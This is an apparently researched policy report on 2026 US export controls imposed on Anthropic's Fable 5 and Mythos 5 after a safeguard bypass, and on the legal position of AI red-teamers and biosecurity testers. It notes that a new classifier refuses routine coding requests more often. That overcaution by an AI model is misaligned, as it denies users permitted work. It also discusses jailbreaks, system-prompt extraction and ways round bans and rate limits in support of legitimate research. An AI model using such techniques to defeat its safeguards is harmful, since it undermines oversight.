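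Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. But it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so a programmer looking for an ordinary bug was more likely to get a refusal in July than on launch day.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with an executive order that had ruled out mandatory preclearance four weeks earlier.

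### The security concern and Anthropic's reply

The letter gave no specific reason for the restrictions, and the government has not published its evidence. The best-known concern comes from Amazon's report. Nolan also mentions reported worries about unauthorised Chinese access. The letter of 26 June referred to "diversion risks", meaning that the models might reach people who were not supposed to have them.

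Anthropic replied on 12 June that the technique had exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. No tester had found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, no developer could release anything new.

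This reply left some things out. Anthropic's later account adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Stack reports that, a few days before the order, the head of AISI's red team said its cybersecurity team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. Anthropic's statement could still be accurate, since this describes progress rather than a completed jailbreak. But the company also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would give the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for its vetted partners.

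That possibility is a better argument for the order than the flaws Amazon found. If only the classifiers separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, a government might reasonably want to pause access when it learns of a gap in them, before it knows how large the gap is. The argument does not apply to Mythos 5, which the order also covered, because that model had fewer safeguards to bypass and was already limited to vetted users. To justify including it, officials would need evidence that one of those users had leaked access or was about to, and they have not published any.

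Kessler told the committee that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, is responsible for assessing such risks. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order, though they may have formed this view only after 12 June.

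BIS did not consult other departments as it does for ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Kessler said letters of this kind don't require such consultation. A few days of review might have revealed the comparison with other models before the shutdown, but it would also have left the gap open longer if the danger had been real.

### Could other models do the same?

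On 14 June, 54 security professionals published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. Katie Moussouris, who had advised the US delegation on the Wassenaar controls, signed it. Two days later it had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

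According to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026), the experts' main factual claim was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, and Chinese models such as Kimi already had equivalent abilities to find insecure code.

The evidence supports them on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also asked eight models to produce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw, and all eight succeeded, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line of models. Moussouris gave TechCrunch a similar account, quoted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, and added that models without Fable's safeguards often don't refuse such requests. All these models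 stayed available during the order, so it didn't make those particular flaws harder for an attacker to find or exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The test was also fairly easy, because the models had to match findings on flaws that Amazon's researchers had already picked out. It doesn't show that Haiku 4.5 would do as well as Fable 5 on a large, unfamiliar program.

The claim fails for Mythos 5 by Stamos's own account. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. The signatories wanted the government to restore both products, but this argument supports restoring only Fable 5.

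The signatories' two main points are also in some tension. They argued that other models could do what Fable 5 did, and that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". If Fable 5 was replaceable for finding flaws, defenders lost little when it went offline, especially since its classifiers already blocked much of their work. The serious loss was probably Mythos 5, which had no equal and which defenders were already using. flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse* accuses many of the signatories of arguing the opposite nine weeks earlier, when they treated the Mythos models as exceptional. Even if the accusation is fair, it doesn't affect the test results.

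Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a bypass on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first point, because eight other models could do the same, and probably on the second. Anthropic benefits from a scale on which its own incident looks minor, but outsiders can check the first point by running the same requests on other models.

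### Whether using a model is an export

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter relied on two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a BIS regulation that lets the agency tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

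The second ground fits the order badly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide requirement.

A more basic question is whether a foreign user of Fable 5 receives an export at all. The deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's source code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, because it reveals nothing. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably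 does receive technology. Yet Anthropic's foreign employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted, at least for Mythos 5.

The government could answer that users can copy a model without seeing its weights through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review replies that a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, yet sharing object code is not a deemed export. It is hard to see why that possibility should be enough for an AI model if it is not enough for ordinary software.

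The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility that a single answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. Instructions for building intrusion software might qualify. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controlling only certain answers, while Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any items that their answers would help to develop.

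Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order. The San Jose company makes software for lawyers and relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented it. The court therefore never decided whether remote use of a model is an export,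 and BIS can make the same argument again.

### The 2015 and 2026 controls compared

| | 2015 draft and later revisions | 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it controlled | Tools for making or directing intrusion software, defined by what they do | Two named AI models |
| Chance to comment | Two months, almost 300 comments | None |
| Who lost access | Nobody under the US draft, which never took effect | Every user of both models |
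| Time until relief | 31 months to the narrower Wassenaar text, 82 to a US rule in force | 14 days for named partners, 18 for everyone |
| Main exemptions | Reporting and responding to security problems, and many kinds of buyer | Organisations on a list |

Lutnick could impose and lift the 2026 order by letter, without persuading 40 other countries or answering public comments. That is largely why the order changed far faster, and also why it did more damage at the start. In 2015 the slow process let Bratus and other critics point out the draft's defects before it affected any sales, but in 2026 the critics could begin only after the models had gone offline.

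The order also cut off AISI, which was evaluating both models when it lost access, The Next Web reports. The restriction on the models therefore stopped some of the testing that might have shown whether it was necessary. An exclusion for safety evaluation, modelled on the 2017 exclusion for reporting software flaws, could have let AISI and other testers continue. Officials would have had to define the exclusion carefully, but they would have had little reason to doubt the identity of AISI, a government body in an allied country.

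For Mythos 5, naming users worked better than exempting a type of tool would have. An exemption for "defensive security software" would cover Mythos 5 whether a bank or a criminal was using it. With a list, Commerce could restore access for some organisations that defend critical infrastructure while keeping everyone else out. But the list covered only US organisations, according to Anthropic, and Lutnick could remove any of them without notice. A small security firm unknown to officials in Washington would have had little chance of getting on it.

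A list of vetted users could not work for Fable 5, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Officials could not vet that many users, so the only options were better safeguards or no public access.

The 2021 US rule offers a middle way that might suit a product like Mythos 5. It exempts classes of buyer, such as banks and insurers, and a seller can determine whether a customer qualifies. A published rule would be more predictable than a private annex and would give access to firms that officials don't know. But the product would also reach more people who shouldn't have it, and Mythos 5 is probably more dangerous than a commercial testing program. Even Anthropic's own vetting did not settle who should have access. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had revoked a global telecoms company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls.

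Stamos worried that the order would set a precedent against American models that do defensive security research. The order might also discourage people from reporting faults. Amazon's researchers found a gap in a competitor's safeguards, and within days the product was unavailable. After that, developers may be more reluctant to let outsiders test their next models, and testers who only want a narrow fault fixed may hesitate to tell a government about it. Anthropic, however, opened a programme for Fable 5 through which outside researchers can submit possible bypasses.

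### Access after the controls

Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic restored it to the US organisations approved on 26 June and continued talks with the government about access for its other partners in the US and abroad. Officials still had a say in who could use Mythos 5, even though the legal requirement had ended.

The voluntary process of 2 June became the main route for new models. The agencies' deadline for the secret tests and the threshold was 1 August. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the process. A developer could still legally decline to take part, but after June it would have to weigh the risk of receiving a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

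Anthropic kept the division between public and restricted products when it launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. In June, AISI had started its evaluation before a US official's letter ended it. No export order was in force in September, but AISI still did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI while giving access to similar US organisations. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, didn't have the model either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

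## Legal protection for penetration testers and AI red teams

The worst that happened to AISI in 2026 was losing access to models it wanted to test. Outside researchers who test an AI system without an invitation can also lose their accounts, and they risk lawsuits and prosecution because much of what they do looks like hacking. Many countries punish making or supplying hacking tools, and nearly all punish accessing a computer without permission. US copyright law also forbids bypassing digital locks.

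### Offences of making and supplying tools

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, is the main treaty on computer crime, and about 80 countries have joined it. Article 6 requires members to make it a crime to produce, sell, import, distribute or obtain a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or interfering with data or systems. The requirement covers only people who act "without right" and intend the program to be used for one of those offences. Article 6 imposes no liability on people with another purpose, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

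Guilt under the treaty therefore depends on both the tool and the intention of the person who makes or holds it. The owner's permission matters mainly as evidence that the intention was innocent. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters settled on "primarily" because they thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a program was built only for crime, and they did not want to cover every lawful program that a criminal might use.

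Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, added in 2006, covers any "article", including any program or data, rather than a particular kind of tool. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used for a computer misuse offence, or to obtain one for that purpose. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in this way. The section has no exception for testers, but a tester hired by a system's owner has little need for one, because access with the owner's consent is not a crime.

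The offence based on belief is harder on people who publish tools. A programmer who posts a free password cracker knows that some criminals will download it. The Act does not define "likely", so it is unclear whether a few bad users out of thousands would be enough to make publishing the tool an offence. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the author built the tool solely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. These factors protect well-known products better than new tools with no users yet.

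Germany's law appeared the harshest of the three. Section 202c of the criminal code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares certain data offences by making, obtaining or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. Read literally, this makes guilt depend on the tool itself. The website of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, soon went offline in Germany, and its developer blamed the new section.

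The Federal Constitutional Court removed most of this worry on 18 May 2009. The head of a security company, a university teacher and a computer user had complained that the section made them criminals. The court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because, on its reading, they faced no real risk of prosecution. Even a program well suited to crime has a criminal purpose only if its author wrote or modified it with that intention, and the intention is visible from outside, for instance in the program's design or advertising.

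The company head also used real malware, which does have a criminal purpose. The court saw no offence in that either, because a company that attacks a client's system with consent is not preparing a crime. So in Germany guilt depends first on what the program's author intended, and then on what the person holding it plans to do. The reference to advertising has the same weakness as the suggestion by Anderson and the other signatories that export officials should read sales brochures.

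Like the Wassenaar controls, these laws probably don't cover most tools for red-teaming chatbots, because getting a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock does not involve breaking into a computer. They may cover an attack on an AI agent if it gives the tester access to someone else's data.

A narrow reading of the tool offence does not protect a researcher who gets into someone else's system. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, in western Germany, fined a freelance programmer €3,000 for doing so. While investigating a fault for a client, the programmer had found a readable password in a software company's product and, without any special hacking tool, used it to connect to the company's database, which held data on other companies' customers.

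### Authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The United States has no general offence of making hacking tools. Its main hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Guilt under this offence therefore depends on what the user was allowed to do. Separate provisions cover damage to computers. Victims can also sue, generally if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year.

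The Act never defines "without authorization", and for years prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms of service could be enough. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to sustain in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Department policy forbade this, but he had a valid login and was entitled to use the database. The court held that his search did not violate the CFAA. A user exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, and their reason for entering does not matter. The court compared this to whether a gate is up or down, but left open whether a contract alone can bar access or whether a technical barrier is necessary.

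A researcher who types a jailbreak prompt (text written to get a model past its safety training) into an ordinary chatbot account is probably staying within authorized access under *Van Buren*, because the company lets customers send text to the model and the answer comes from the model they are allowed to use. If the prompt brings up another customer's conversation, the researcher has obtained something that was off limits, and the argument that the access was authorized looks much weaker.

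Researchers also take a risk if they continue after the company has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power gathered data from Facebook with users' consent. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and continued, and a federal appeals court in California held that its access after the letter was without authorisation. An AI researcher who opens a new account after a ban is doing something similar, though an automated ban may give less notice than a lawyer's letter.

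In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges for good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results primarily to make that type of device or service safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't qualify.

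The policy is useful to researchers, but a statute would protect them much better. Defendants cannot use the policy as a defence in court, and the department can withdraw it without Congress's approval. It doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own hacking laws, or foreign ones. It also doesn't stop a company from suing under the CFAA, which may be the more realistic threat for an academic with no legal budget. The policy covers only "security" flaws, so it may not cover a fault as serious as a model giving worse loan advice to women. It also assumes that the researcher is human, which leaves open who is criminally liable when an AI agent breaks into a system during a test.

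### Digital locks and the 2024 copyright request

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, makes it unlawful to "circumvent" a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was worried about piracy, but software is copyrighted too, so a researcher who breaks a program's protection to look for flaws may violate the section without copying anything to sell.

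Congress wrote in a permanent exemption for security testing that the owner has authorised. It also let the Librarian of Congress add temporary exemptions every three years, on the advice of the Copyright Office. One of these covers good-faith security research and does not always require the manufacturer's permission. For example, a researcher who has lawfully bought a smart lock can break the protection on its software to study it. This exemption suits products that people buy and take home better than it suits a chatbot, which stays on the company's servers.

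Section 1201 also restricts the supply of tools made mainly for circumvention, and the temporary exemptions do not lift that restriction. A researcher can therefore have the right to bypass an access control but no lawful supplier for the tool needed to do it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, thinks most people who qualify for one need outside help to use it. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) warns that without such help an exemption may be "a de facto nullity".

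In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption to let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics asked for a broader exemption. It would cover AI "trustworthiness" research, meaning good-faith testing for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement or other harmful outputs. They feared that the existing exemption for security research did not cover such faults.

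The exemption had strong support. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) describes an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said that fear of legal consequences was discouraging independent testing. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner favoured protection for research into harmful outputs, and NTIA supported the exemption.

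The opponents included film studios, record companies and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Because manufacturers were putting AI into disc players and televisions, the licensing bodies feared that an exemption for AI systems would let people break the protection on films. They also objected that the researchers had not shown which digital locks they needed to break, and this simpler objection turned out to matter more.

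### Why the Copyright Office refused

The U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusal in October 2024, and the Librarian followed its advice. The test is whether section 1201 will more likely than not harm people's ability to make lawful uses of copyrighted works over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the office accepted that the research is valuable and probably does not infringe copyright, but concluded that section 1201 was not what hindered the researchers. It examined three obstacles that they had named.

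The first was the account login. It controls access to a work, so breaking through it could violate section 1201. But the researchers weren't proposing to break in. When a company banned them, they opened another account or borrowed a colleague's. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point have held that entering a valid password is not circumvention, even if the owner never authorized the person using it.

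Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, were an even easier case for the office. They make users wait, and the office did not think waiting counts as supplying the "information, or a process or a treatment" that section 1201 describes. Some researchers' software responds to a limit by pausing for longer and longer between requests. OpenAI's own documentation explained how to do this, so it was hard to call it a way round OpenAI's controls. Other researchers switch internet addresses, and the office thought this was probably not circumvention either.

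Developers safeguard a model by filtering its inputs and outputs, adding hidden instructions to the user's text (the "system prompt"), and training the model to refuse some requests. The office found that none of these safeguards works like a lock, because a nearly endless variety of prompts gets through in ordinary use. In one study it cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them. A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard, but the system processes it the same way as any other prompt.

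NTIA agreed with the Copyright Office about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one kind of jailbreak. NTIA thought that a researcher circumvents a technical measure by using a clever request to extract a system prompt that the developer trained the model not to reveal. This argument is reasonable, since the developer tried to hide the text and the user would not otherwise see it. The office replied only briefly that jailbreaking, as the researchers had described it, was unlikely to fall under section 1201.

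The office was also unconvinced by the evidence of harm. *MasterKey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. A researcher who showed that the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures lost several accounts, but opened new ones and finished the project. In both cases the company was controlling access to its own service, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have prevented the suspensions.

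The researchers answered that fear of section 1201 discouraged research in general, and pointed to the 350 signatures. The office wanted specific examples of research abandoned because of the section, and found none. That standard is hard to meet, because people who drop a project out of fear rarely say so publicly. But the office did not require lawsuits or threatening letters, and naming a few abandoned projects would have made the researchers' case much stronger.

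Their proposed exemption covered research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system with the permission of its owner or operator. Researchers who test a company's chatbot against its wishes meet neither condition, and those who have permission don't need an exemption. NTIA saw this problem and removed the permission requirement from its own draft, but the Copyright Office had "significant reservations" about doing so. Without the requirement, the exemption would have applied mainly to servers that researchers had no legal right to use, and answering large numbers of test prompts costs the company money.

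### How the refusal helped the researchers

The researchers and NTIA had asked the Copyright Office to say so plainly if it thought these methods fell outside section 1201, and it did. A researcher whom a company threatens under section 1201 for using jailbreak prompts can now quote the office in reply. A Center for Cybersecurity Policy post co-written by Harley Geiger, who represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceeding, calls the office's reasoning "actually good news". An exemption might even have done some harm because, as the office pointed out, it could imply that these methods were unlawful for anyone who didn't meet its conditions.

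The protection is still fairly weak. The office, working from what it called a thin record, wrote that the methods "likely" or "apparently" fell outside the section, and a court could disagree. The finding does not cover researchers who break encryption or copy protection to study bias. It also has no effect on the CFAA, under which some of the same acts are riskier. The table shows this for a researcher who has no permission from the company.

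| Researcher's method | Section 1201 | CFAA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak prompts from a valid account | Probably outside, according to the Copyright Office | Probably lawful if they expose nobody else's data |
| New account after a ban | Probably outside | Uncertain, and worse after a written demand to stop |
| Switching internet addresses to avoid a limit | Probably outside | Uncertain, and Power lost after switching addresses to get round a block |
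| Extracting a hidden system prompt | Disputed between the Copyright Office and NTIA | Uncertain |
| Breaking through a login page | Could be a violation | Probably an offence |

All five methods may also break the company's terms of service, and the company can close the account whatever the two statutes say.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) were mainly concerned with account closures in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Several of them had also taken part in the copyright proceeding. They observed that outside researchers concentrated on models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone could download and test without risking an account. This skews the evidence, because most people use models that run on company servers. Some developers had programmes that gave outside researchers access, but the developers chose who took part and could favour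 friendly researchers.

The paper proposes that developers make two promises. Under the legal safe harbour, they would promise not to sue people for good-faith research on safety, security or trustworthiness, provided the researchers follow accepted practice for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, they would promise not to suspend the researchers' accounts for that work. The paper proposes both because a researcher whose account is closed can't continue, even if protected from lawsuits. The Copyright Office quoted the paper on this point as evidence that an exemption would not solve the problem.

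An obvious objection is that attackers would claim the protection too, just as APT31 claimed to be a security researcher when it used Gemini.

Under a legal promise not to sue good-faith researchers, a company has to judge someone's good faith only if it wants to sue, and by then there is a record of what the person did. An attacker who sold the results or used them against a real target has broken the promise's conditions, so having claimed to be a researcher gives them no protection.

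The technical promise is more difficult, because the developer has to decide whether to suspend an account while the suspicious activity is still happening. If it waits to find out who is behind the account, an attacker gets more time. The paper suggests that developers let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers reasons and an independent appeal. Vetting in advance keeps out most attackers but also excludes good testers with no institution behind them. An appeal is open to everyone, but the research stops until somebody hears it, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

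The researchers' copyright proposal borrowed its conditions from the existing exemption for security research, and these conditions would also exclude many false claims. Testing for bias or harmful outputs had to be the sole purpose. The researcher had to work in an environment designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to make the AI system more trustworthy. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers also proposed stating explicitly that someone who met these conditions could still be liable under other laws, including the CFAA, so even if the office had granted their full request, they could still have been liable under the main US hacking law.

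Portugal has since set strict conditions of this kind in Decree-Law 125/2025, which exempts security researchers from punishment for some computer offences, including illegal access. They must be looking for flaws they did not create, seek no profit beyond their normal pay, and report what they find at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. They may not steal passwords, deceive staff, install malware or overload the system. Once the flaw is fixed, they have ten days to delete any data they obtained. An attacker would find it hard to meet these conditions, and a court could check most of them. But they suit ordinary software flaws much better than weaknesses in AI models, many of which have no fix, so the deadline for deleting data might never start to run.

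### Company promises, bills and the next copyright round

A company's promise can protect a researcher more than the Justice Department's policy can. The CFAA applies to access without authorisation, and circumvention under section 1201 means acting without the copyright owner's authority. If a company announces in advance that it authorises good-faith testing of its own model, a tester who keeps to its terms has a strong argument that no violation took place. The tester could also use that argument against state prosecutors.

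HackerOne, a company that runs programmes in which organisations invite outsiders to report flaws, published a standard promise of this kind for AI research in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to make limited exceptions to its terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. If a bank's customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model, for example, the model's developer can't authorise anyone to attack the bank. HackerOne had raised the same problem with the Copyright Office in 2024.

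Many company programmes are narrower and cover only the faults the company wants to hear about. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, for example, collects possible ways round the model's safeguards. A researcher who studies whether the model treats job applicants fairly may find no programme to join. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that companies generally write their disclosure policies to exclude faults unrelated to security.

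Legislators have also focused mostly on security. In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry published a draft law to exempt researchers who access a system to find a flaw and report it, which might have helped someone in the Jülich programmer's position. The governing coalition collapsed two days later, before parliament could consider the draft. In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers, but not outsiders who find them by testing. The state laws on frontier AI have no safe harbour for outside testers either.

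Researchers have another chance to seek a copyright exemption in the current round, which follows the timetable in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and in October the office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must send their evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. The office plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for good-faith security research should survive. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

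The 2024 refusal makes it fairly clear that researchers requesting a new exemption for AI research would have to identify a real digital lock, such as encryption on a model inside a device, and show that section 1201, rather than fear of losing an account, had stopped their work. The three-year cycle makes this harder, as NTIA complained in 2024. The studies in the last round tested GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and by the time any new exemption takes effect, researchers will be testing models that are not yet released.

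## Testing AI for biological weapons information and child abuse images

A developer can protect outside testers from hacking laws by giving them permission, but that permission doesn't help when the law restricts the material a test produces. US export rules limit who may see certain information about dangerous pathogens and toxins, and most countries ban sexual images of children altogether. Testers usually have to ask a model for such material to find out whether it will produce it, and if it does, they then possess the restricted material.

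Under export law, a team of US citizens can generally question a model about pathogens and read the answers, but may need a licence before a foreign colleague sees them. A child abuse image, by contrast, is illegal as soon as someone makes it, regardless of who sees it.

### How export rules reach biological tests

Between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their advanced models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. Developers therefore test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the specialists they need for these tests are foreign. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how US export controls can keep these specialists from seeing the test questions, the model's answers or the final report.

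The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls unpublished information needed to develop, produce or use certain pathogens and toxins, such as the Nipah virus and ricin. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department controls information about biological agents designed or modified for military use. Both agencies treat releasing controlled information to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export", so a British specialist in San Francisco may not be allowed to read an AI model's answer that an American colleague has obtained.

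The BIS rules are much milder than ITAR. They require no licence for sending certain biological technologies to members of the Australia Group, 43 mostly Western governments that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. A British or Canadian tester can therefore often receive the technology without a licence, while a South African one may need one. ITAR has exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but they exclude controlled information about biological agents, so a developer needs State Department approval for nearly every foreign tester. The rules therefore hinder testing most when the information is most dangerous, which is also when the government has the best reason to review who receives it.

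The exclusions for published information rarely help, because companies keep their test questions and results confidential. A report on how to get weapons advice out of a model could also help someone misuse the model.

Approval from either agency can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay its release, keep foreign experts out of the test or risk heavy penalties. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that some will test less.

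They don't name a test that a company dropped or weakened for this reason. Their best evidence is a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025, in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI benefits from lighter regulation, but it also runs these tests and knows what obstructs them. The Copyright Office, which wanted specific examples of abandoned research, would probably have found this evidence insufficient.

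A smaller concern is that BIS forbids US citizens to provide any service, anywhere in the world, that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Read literally, this rule might cover a researcher who gets a model to describe part of the process. Bloomfield and colleagues think it shouldn't, because testing a model is very different from developing a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm in writing that it doesn't.

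### Model answers as controlled technology

An opposing concern is that export agencies pay too little attention to what models tell their users. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer containing controlled information is controlled, just as a leaked blueprint would be. Alan Rozenshtein raised a similar theory about Fable 5.

The article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, a legal research group. The institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, and had an ITAR expert assess the answers. Every model produced information that ITAR would probably control in at least one category of military equipment. The institute did not build anything to check that the answers were right. It also kept the categories secret, so the test doesn't show that the models gave out controlled biological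 information.

Just Security argues that a model's answers can fall under the rules even though its training data is largely public, because the model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. An answer given to one user also doesn't count as published merely because anyone can use the model.

If this is right, the developer is probably the exporter whenever a foreign customer receives such an answer. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company could be liable even if the customer tricked the model. No company could reliably prevent such violations, because an expert may need hours to decide whether a single answer is controlled, and users can lie about their location and citizenship.

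The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Law Reform Institute, and their case for easier testing depends on the same claim that a model's answer can be controlled technology. A company that says it needs a licence to show an answer to a British tester can't easily deny that it exports the same answer when a British customer receives it.

Bloomfield and colleagues think this liability is useful because it gives companies a reason to find out what their models will reveal. That seems right only if companies expect the agencies to enforce the rules. Otherwise a company might prefer not to know, since a thorough test would create written proof that its model gives out controlled information.

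### Guidance, licences and exceptions

Official guidance would be the quickest fix. BIS and the State Department could confirm that good-faith testing does not count as helping to build a weapon, explain which licences apply, and promise to answer applications by a deadline. In December 2025 Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking for such guidance. But guidance would not change the rules, so a foreign tester who needs a licence would still need one.

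Both agencies can already issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated exchanges with named foreign parties. These suit permanent employees, who can start work on each new model without another application, but are less useful for a specialist the company needs for two weeks.

Companies can also adopt a technology control plan, a set of internal rules that universities and defence contractors have long used. It typically includes staff screening, training and logs of who has used an unreleased model. The plan helps a company avoid accidentally showing controlled material to staff who aren't allowed to see it, but it doesn't give those staff permission to see it.

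OpenAI asked for a general authorisation that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrower exception from both sets of rules. It would cover approved organisations, which might have to screen their staff, keep records for the government and accept regular audits. It might also be limited to foreign testers from low-risk countries.

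The narrower version seems better. The main danger is that a hostile government places someone on a testing team. Screening and audits might prevent that, but a promise to use the material only for safety would do little. A nationality limit is crude because it excludes honest experts from some countries and admits a spy who holds an accepted passport, but officials can apply it quickly.

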